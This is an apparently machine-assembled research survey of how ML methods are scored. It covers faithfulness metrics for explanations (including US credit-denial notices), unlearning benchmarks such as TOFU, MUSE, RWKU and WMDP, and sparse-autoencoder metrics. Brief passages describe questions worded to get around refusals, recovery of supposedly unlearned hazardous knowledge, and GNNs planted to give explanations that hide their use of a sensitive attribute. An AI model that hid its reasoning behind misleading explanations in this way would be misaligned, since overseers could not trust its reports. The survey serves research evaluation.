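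A hypothetical model reads three words, A, B and C. Its score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if A, B or both are present, and rises by 0.2 if C is present. In a film review, A and B might be "superb" and "brilliant". With all three words present, the score is 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with only these words | Score without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
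| {A} | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

{A} beats {C} on sufficiency because A alone keeps most of the score, but {C} beats {A} on comprehensiveness because deleting A changes nothing while B is still there. The ranking of the two-word rationales {A, B} and {A, C} also reverses between the two metrics. All these figures are exact, so measurement error cannot explain the reversals. The full set {A, B, C} does best on both metrics, but readers can't learn from it which words mattered.

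Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some score and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness. One such case is enough, so the definition establishes that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. Their proof uses a model with four features and three attributions, each of which ranks first on a different metric. Adding a feature never lowers that model's score, so the reversals do not depend on an especially strange model.

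Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which distribution of perturbations, μ, the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model's input has a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Deleting word A or word B alone leaves the output unchanged, deleting both lowers it by 0.6, and deleting word C lowers it by 0.2. Compare the attributions (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) for A, B and C. If μ is a one-word deletion with each word equally likely, the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.06. If μ is instead an even split between deleting A and B together and deleting C alone, the first has an infidelity of 0.18 and the second 0.

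Reversals also occur with trained models. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four explanation methods to a network's decision about the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last. Another metric measures the fraction of words that must be removed, in order of importance, to change the network's decision. It ranked LIME first and word omission last. The other two methods kept their ranks, so the rank correlation between the two metrics on this sentence is −0.8.

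### Which comparisons, and what counts as success

Shanklin and colleagues write all such metrics in one form:

Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Each ω is a comparison between the original input x and an altered input x′. The distribution ν determines which comparisons the evaluator makes, the rule ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the scores into a single number, usually by averaging. The paper rewrites eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them appear below.

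| Metric | Altered input | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | A small squared error in the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with higher total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large drop in the score | One comparison |
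| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | The input with more and more of its top-ranked features altered | A large drop in the score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A score close to or above the original | One comparison |
| Insertion | A blurred image with its top-ranked pixels gradually restored | A high score | Weighted mean |

The remaining two metrics alter either the important or the unimportant features and measure the size of the change, whether the score rises or falls. If deleting a feature raises the score, the feature therefore counts as important under the first of these metrics but counts against a rationale under comprehensiveness.

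This comparison is Shanklin and colleagues' main evidence that the metrics share one idea of faithfulness and differ only in the choices it leaves open. They also argue more directly that accuracy requires a definite claim, which an explanation of this kind does not provide. The rationale {A} could mean that the prediction depends on A, which is false in the example because B can replace it. It could also mean that A is enough for a high score, which is roughly true. The general demand for accuracy cannot determine which reading is right, but the explanation's intended use may.

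Shanklin and colleagues' evidence for a shared idea depends partly on the form they chose, which admits only metrics that assess an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and the table could not show this deeper dispute. Shanklin and colleagues describe such a rival view themselves, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

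### Reasons for denying credit

They test the argument on a case with legal consequences. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The duty goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and correct mistakes in their records.

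Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate these notices for complex models. Their procedure groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the rejected applicant with the profile of an approved one. It switches the factors from the approved profile's values to the applicant's one by one and records how much each switch adds to the predicted risk of default. Because these amounts depend on the order of the switches, the procedure averages them over all possible orders, which gives each factor's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The notice then names the k factors with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice with the best score on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so a lender that uses the procedure adopts a particular definition of faithfulness.

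One of its choices is the approved profile, and Shanklin and colleagues think the setting justifies one close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more from the distance to the threshold than from a comparison with an excellent borrower. The official interpretation also lists comparing the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the threshold as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, though its published illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The legal support is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the interpretation's other example compares the applicant with all applicants and the rules require no single method.

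The setting does not determine how to divide credit among factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

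Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, as with words A and B. Splitting joint effects at least avoids counting the same effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the procedure still has to justify that split, because the notice is also meant to help people find errors. They leave the assessment and aggregation choices to later work. Context has therefore narrowed one of several choices, and one of those still open can change the reasons an applicant reads.

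### Testing the metrics

Other researchers have tried to test whether the metrics work at all. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues made an early attempt in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using statistics from psychological testing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained its decisions with four saliency methods. As a negative control, they added an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the network.

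Tomsett and colleagues calculated one of their metrics, AOPC, in two ways. The network's confidence should fall quickly if the evaluator replaces the most relevant pixels first, and slowly if the evaluator starts with the least relevant. The two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was one of the two best "explanations" in the version that starts with the least relevant pixels. Tomsett and colleagues suspect that this version favours methods that highlight edges, because those methods rank large blocks of uniform colour as least important, and recolouring those blocks removes little information.

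The rankings also changed from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Values below 0.65 are often considered too low, and the highest in the study was 0.48. Different metrics agreed poorly. The rank correlation between AOPC (most relevant first) and a metric that changes one pixel at a time ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one task, and they present these results only as proof that such metrics can be inconsistent.

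Chan and colleagues asked instead how often a metric scores a real explanation above one with random importance values. They tested six metrics on two text classifiers and three datasets, with 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, scoring the real explanation higher about 74% to 77% of the time on average. The worst metric, which only checks whether removing the top word changes the decision, did so about 8% to 10% of the time, mainly because it gave both explanations in most pairs the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend the top two metrics. But those two reverse the order of {A} and {C}, so the test can rule out weak metrics without helping anyone choose between the top two.

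The test also assumes that real methods nearly always produce better explanations than chance. That is doubtful for some graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify networks of nodes and links, such as molecules. An explanation for such a model is usually a subgraph, a part of the input network that supposedly determined the output. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, studied models that produce their own explanations and found limitations in the models and the metrics. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, summarise the finding by saying that popular designs seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

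Azzolin and colleagues also found a fault in common metrics of necessity that a choice of definition does not excuse. These metrics delete the whole explanation, or a random share of it, and measure how the output changes. Azzolin and colleagues want an explanation to contain all the relevant links and no others, but they prove that these metrics are insensitive to irrelevant links, so someone can pad an explanation without lowering its score. When they enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the score on a popular metric rose slightly, from 18 to 21 out of 100, while the score on a version that deletes a fixed number of links fell from 54 to 34.

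Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, checked fidelity metrics against decision trees, which reach a prediction through a visible series of yes-or-no tests. They trained a tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, and treated the pixels it tested for each image as the true explanation. They expected this explanation to score 1 on three of the metrics, but it averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. On Infidelity, where they expected 0, it averaged 5.99. They conclude that the metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

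The experiment doesn't fully support that verdict. The tree shows which pixels it tested, but not how much weight each should get. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose to weight pixels by how well a test separates the training examples. Two of the metrics compare these weights with a different quantity, how far the output moves for a single image. The metric that averaged 0.22 is a form of AOPC, an average drop in the model's output. Its highest possible value depends on the model and the image, so a perfect explanation need not score 1. Even with a transparent model, someone must decide what an explanation's numbers represent before it can meaningfully be called perfect.

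Metrics for explanations in ordinary language disagree too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for questions from the ECQA dataset. The metrics disagreed on 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. A difference in strictness can't explain all of this, because each metric passed some explanations that the other failed.

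### Inputs unlike anything in training

A separate problem affects almost every metric that alters the input. A film review reduced to three words, or a photograph with a hundred grey dots, may look nothing like the model's training data. If the model's confidence drops sharply, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause was the missing features or the unfamiliar input. *GInX-Eval* (2023) raises the same objection for graphs, which can fall outside the training data once an evaluator removes some of their links.

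The colour used to replace pixels can affect faithfulness scores. Tomsett and colleagues used either the dataset's average colour or random colours. Changing only this choice changed which saliency method scored best on AOPC (most relevant first), and the rank correlation between the two versions' scores was between 0.57 and 0.77. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues repeated their own experiment on images with textured backgrounds, where blacked-out patches stand out more than on the original black. Two metrics' average scores fell, from 0.79 to 0.30 and from 0.78 to 0.49. Average infidelity, which has no upper limit and is hard to interpret, rose to about 86 million. The AOPC variant hardly changed. Each dataset had its own decision tree, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

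*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) adds that a metric may work too much like the method it evaluates. Word omission finds important words by deleting them, so a metric that also deletes words is likely to favour it. A high score may then show only that the two procedures are similar.

Some remedies avoid unnatural inputs but measure something different. A procedure called ROAR removes the pixels an explanation marks as important from the training images, then trains a new model on what is left. If accuracy drops sharply, the pixels mattered. The altered images are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them, but it is not the model that needed explaining. ROAR also requires a lot of computing and can assess only an explanation method as a whole, not a single explanation.

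Another option is to fill the gaps with values that are plausible given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey call this a conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where S is the set of remaining features. The simpler approach draws the missing values from a reference distribution, ignoring the remaining features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. The conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses if it helps predict one that the model does use. A lender might reject that as a description of its model, but someone looking for stand-ins for a protected characteristic might find it useful.

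### When perfect faithfulness tells the reader nothing

Some researchers question the goal as well as the metrics. Azzolin and colleagues argue that optimising for faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal". They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation affects it. An explanation that is both is strictly faithful.

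They then consider graph networks that are injective, which roughly means that the network never gives different inputs the same internal result. Each layer of such a network passes information one link further. To classify a node, a network with L layers uses every node within L links of it, and each of them affects the output at least slightly. A strictly faithful explanation must therefore include exactly these nodes. If the task is to classify the whole graph, the explanation is the whole graph. Either way, the explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so nobody can use it to find out what the network learned. The rationale {A, B, C} has much the same defect.

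Shanklin and colleagues cite this conclusion as one of the sobering results their account is meant to answer. They hold that faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that an explanation can be definitively judged once someone states what it claims. Strict faithfulness is one very demanding specification. A credit notice that lists four reasons does not claim that nothing else in the application had any effect, so failing the strict standard is no objection to it.

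The reply limits where the theorem applies without refuting it, and so do Azzolin and colleagues. They point out that developers can settle for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole input. They also exempt modular networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another makes the prediction from it. In practice, though, information often leaks between the parts. When Azzolin and colleagues made the final step of several such networks use only the selected subgraph, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 cases, although accuracy fell in two. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds a simple linear classifier to similar networks as a second channel. Faithfulness rose considerably on a dataset where the classifier could handle part of the task, and changed little on another where it offered no advantage.

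The two sides also agree on much. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a different choice of permitted changes can move an explanation's score by as much as the scale allows. They warn that a bank could exploit this by reporting a flattering score and withholding the settings. In their experiments with three models, rankings also changed with the settings, but often by margins smaller than the variation between training runs, so the proof is the better evidence. Shanklin and colleagues likewise want evaluators to publish and justify their choices.

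However, specifying the claim does not catch every failure. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin et al., 2026) describes graph networks that predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers. Such explanations can arise naturally in training, and an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most faithfulness metrics can miss them, but the paper introduces a new metric that marks them as unfaithful in both cases.

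## Several goals under one name in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it forgets something, such as one person's data, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. Researchers use the word "unlearning" for separate goals that can conflict, whereas the rival metrics of faithfulness arguably share one idea. A method may achieve one goal and miss another, so a paper may report successful unlearning without testing for the goal its reader cares about.

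Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think this also covers models trained on the data, though that is still debated. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), nobody can find a person's record inside a model's parameters and delete it as if from a database. A company can delete the record from the training data and train a new model, but this costs too much to repeat for every request, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to get the same result. Once generative models arrived, researchers also began to use "unlearning" to mean controlling what a model outputs.

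### Three goals

The original goal is retraining equivalence. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget (the forget set) and R = D∖F the rest (the retain set). Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Let Θ_R be the random model that comes from training on R alone, Θ′ the model after unlearning, and 𝓛 the probability distribution of each. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define exact unlearning as

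𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R),

and approximate unlearning as

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of distance between distributions and τ is a tolerance. Both conditions must hold for every D and F. One popular version, borrowed from privacy research, requires that for every set S of possible models

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

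A second goal is output suppression, stopping a model from producing certain content, whatever it has learned. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spider-Man might still produce a picture that resembles him. A filter can block such pictures, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

The third goal is to remove a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. No list of training texts defines such a capability, so someone has to decide what it includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. They class this goal with suppression, but the two can differ, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge.

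### What four benchmarks score

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *TOFU* (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then give the unlearning method the model, a forget set covering 2, 10 or 20 authors, and a retain set covering the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the rest of the model's training data should contain nothing about them. Training a reference model on the retain set alone also takes little compute.

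For each question q about a forgotten author, the truth ratio compares wrong answers â with a paraphrase ã of the correct one:

R_truth = mean of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

The exponents correct for answer length, and a low ratio means the model still favours the correct answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test's p-value, called "forget quality", is relevant to retraining equivalence, and a high value means the test found no clear difference between the two sets of ratios.

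When the task was to forget two authors, none of the four baseline methods scored above 0.01 on the language model Llama 2. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a method that reached 0.99. This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because two authors supply only 40 questions. With so few questions, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.3 at some point before p falls below 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for 400 questions. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers used TOFU without the reference model and counted any failure to reproduce the correct answer as forgetting.

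*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. An unlearning method receives a forget set, a model trained on the text and, if it needs one, a retain set. Three criteria concern the person who asked for the deletion. The model should not continue passages from the forget set word for word, answer questions about them or reveal that they were in its training data. Three others concern the company. The model should stay useful, and the method should work on large requests and repeated ones. The table gives some results for the news articles. The first three columns of figures are ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the original wording or the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

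| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy leakage (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forgotten text less likely. The resulting model gets a perfect 0 on the first two measures, but the retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 because it can guess common phrases and some answers. Lee and colleagues state that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained one, yet they count any score at or below the retrained model's as a success. These two measures therefore mainly test suppression. Privacy leakage comes closer to testing equivalence with retraining, because it compares how well a membership inference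 attack works on the unlearned and retrained models. None of the eight methods came within the permitted 5 points of zero on either set of texts. Gradient ascent came closest, with 5.2 on the news articles, but the resulting model could no longer answer questions about the articles it was meant to keep.

*RWKU* (2024), by Jin, Cao and colleagues, gives the unlearning method only a model and the name of one of 200 famous people, with no texts to forget or retain. The 13,131 test questions include sentences with blanks, direct questions and questions worded to get around a refusal. Others test neighbouring facts. A model that has to forget Stephen King should no longer correctly answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still correctly answer who played Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark has no retrained model for comparison, so it tests how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

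Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, aimed to remove hazardous capabilities. They commissioned 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that relate to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. Unlearning methods use research papers and code documents on the hazardous topics, plus general text to help preserve the model's other abilities. A method succeeds if accuracy on the questions falls towards 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, change little. An early version of a method now called RMU cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, but its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A paper from November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, still measures success this way.

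Li and colleagues checked their proxy against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. To test whether a model might keep the knowledge but refuse to use it, they also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from its internal activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. However, Yoon and colleagues cite later work that recovered apparently forgotten knowledge from unlearned models by rewording questions or making modest further changes to the models.

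### A model that only refuses

Carmen Montenegro, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes historical fiction. The probabilities below are also invented, and they are adjusted for length as in the truth ratio.

| Model | Usual reply about her genre | Correct answer | Average wrong answer | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Historical fiction | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Retrained without her | A guess, such as romance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
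| Trained to refuse | "I do not know the answer" | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.1 |

The refusing model passes a test of suppression because it never names the genre. It even does better than the retrained model, which sometimes guesses correctly. But the refusing model fails a test of retraining equivalence because its truth ratio has not changed. It would also fail a multiple-choice test scored like WMDP, which takes the most probable option as the model's answer, because the correct answer is still ten times as probable as the average wrong one.

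Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3 to say it did not know the answers to questions about a famous person. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, and a membership inference measure hardly changed. Its score on questions about neighbouring facts also fell, from 85.3 to 45.6. The same training had almost no effect on a smaller model, Phi-3, so the result depends on the model as well as the method.

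### Small changes to the tests

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Thaker and colleagues then changed the questions in ways an ordinary user might by accident.

One test on the TOFU benchmark put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse often rejected the whole prompt, so its measured retention dropped sharply. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material, usually did the same, but in one example it let the prompt through and revealed the forgotten author's name. Gradient ascent's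 score changed much less, although it started lower.

For WMDP, researchers replaced one wrong option in each harmless MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts to be forgotten. The correct option stayed the same, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30 points in college biology and by 28 points overall, to around the level of guessing. This shows that RMU did much more damage to other knowledge than the standard test had revealed, but not that it failed to remove the hazardous knowledge.

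Some high scores had little to do with forgetting. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name with an apology. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the forget questions in TOFU and none of the retain questions. As they acknowledge, a fixed apology doesn't meet TOFU's standard of matching a retrained model, so the filter passes only the simplified version of the test. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the testing software's introduction to each question, which named the topic. The word "college" appeared in many harmless topics and no hazardous ones. Without that introduction, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

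These results concern particular methods and models from 2024, and later benchmarks test more broadly. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) cites several, including LUME, which combines multiple tasks; RippleBench, which measures effects on related knowledge; and *The Unlearning Mirage*, a framework for dynamic evaluation. Broader questions can expose more damage and more leaks, but they can't show that an unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the data unless there is a retrained model, or a good substitute, to compare it with.

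### Outputs and internal features

Even when researchers have a retrained model, they must decide what to compare. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) applied nine methods to make an image classifier forget 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and compared the results with a network retrained on the other 900. Their output score combines four differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks. Their representation score compares the networks' internal features on other image collections, and how well those features can be used to classify the new images. On both scores, 1 means a perfect match with the retrained network.

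| Method | Output score | Representation score |
|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random labelling | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the retained images, moves from sixth place to third. The two rankings otherwise mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. More seriously, every method left the network's features more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's. Kim and colleagues also found that changing only the final layer produced much the same features and output scores as changing the whole network. This suggests that the methods mainly alter how the network turns features into labels.

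The representation score has its own weakness, which is that a network that has forgotten nothing can score well. The original network is a natural negative control, but it already resembles the retrained one because both learn many of the same features from the remaining 900 classes. Applying the formula to the published figures gives the original network about 0.81, which would place it joint third, level with plain fine-tuning and above six of the methods. Kim and colleagues partly address this by combining the two scores. They also add a harder test, in which the forgotten classes resemble the images used for evaluation, so that the original and retrained networks differ more. Their approach applies to removing whole classes from image classifiers, and they do not claim that it would detect the removal of a single photograph or work directly on generative models.

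### Restricting the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other work names such as suppression, editing or alignment. Thaker and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 2024.

The best case for the restriction comes from data whose influence goes beyond the facts it contains. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at other problems because it was trained on the solutions. A model retrained without them would lose whatever ability came only from them. Data poisoning raises the same issue, since an attacker plants examples to change a model's behaviour, not to have it memorise them.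 Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to undo the effects of such examples.

Many users, however, need suppression. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating their home address gains little from retraining equivalence if the address also appears on a page outside the forget set. The retrained model might still repeat the address or make up a wrong one. Yoon and colleagues accept both points and reply that unlearning guarantees neither silence nor accuracy. This defends their definition, but they also concede that meeting it would not help this person. Suppression has limits too. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any filter can anticipate every harmful use of a model's outputs, and they do not expect either kind of unlearning method to deliver full legal compliance.

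Another objection is that few researchers can afford to retrain a large commercial model. Yoon and colleagues would accept a stated substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data. Researchers without a substitute could claim suppression instead. Yoon and colleagues also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, with labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each label has its own standard of evidence. This seems more practical, because the broad usage is well established and the confusion comes mostly from testing one goal and claiming another.

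Neither naming scheme settles every dispute about retraining equivalence. The strict definition does not specify the distance measure, Dist, and Yoon and colleagues allow it to compare either parameters or behaviour. A network like those in Kim and colleagues' study could count as unlearned when judged by its outputs but not when judged by its internal features, so researchers who adopt the strict definition still have to say which distance they mean.

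## Proxy metrics for interpretability without ground truth

Unlearning researchers can at least retrain a small model to see what successful forgetting looks like, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents internally. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding those concepts, and their developers compare versions with proxy metrics. Two studies from 2026 tested these metrics and found that scores on some of them fell as training went on, and that several hardly distinguished a trained SAE from one with parts fixed at random values.

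### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model used in most of these studies, the list has 2,304 entries. Single entries usually respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has entries. It gives each feature a direction fᵢ and adds up the few that are relevant:

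x = Σ aᵢ fᵢ, with most of the strengths aᵢ equal to zero.

An SAE tries to recover the features from activation vectors alone. Its encoder turns x into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and its decoder rebuilds x from the latents that are active:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most latents to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes. In the original design, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent and label it, for example, as "legal terms".

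A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well with few active latents and still not learn the right features. Suppose the model has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig". An SAE with a latent for each needs two active latents for a text about pigs. It could use only one if it learned a latent for the sum of both directions and a "mammal" latent that stays off for pigs. The reconstruction would be just as good, but anyone using the "mammal" latent to detect mammals would miss pigs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call this problem feature absorption in *SAEBench*. They also note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent each time without explaining anything.

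Researchers disagree about what a feature is. SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, but some researchers think that certain features spread over curved surfaces or other shapes.

### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Most earlier papers judged a new SAE by how well it reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight metrics to give a fuller picture and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

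Sparse probing tests whether a few latents capture a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. The evaluator runs labelled texts through the model and the SAE, then picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from those latents, and its accuracy on new texts is the score.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender to predict profession. The evaluator finds the N latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers. If accuracy is 60% for the biased classifier, 75% after the latents are set to zero, and 90% for a classifier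 trained on balanced data, SCR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the evaluator trains a separate classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. The evaluator then zeroes the N latents that matter most to one classifier. If that classifier's accuracy falls by 12 points and the others fall by 2 points on average, the score is 0.10. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate latents.

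In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. An LLM judge then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score measures how often the judge is right.

SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The remaining metrics cover reconstruction, absorption and unlearning.

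The Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity, although it reconstructed inputs slightly worse than some other SAEs. It trains nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input without the later latents, so general concepts tend to end up in the smallest set. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on other metrics, but two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best are SCR and TPP.

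### Scores that move when nothing has changed

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited its measures of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first scored one fixed SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any spread in the scores is noise.

Chanin used that spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. If a metric's standard deviation is σ, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 2σ². Because σ is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.776. The smallest trustworthy difference is 2.776 × √2 × s, or about 3.93 times the estimated standard deviation s.

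| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
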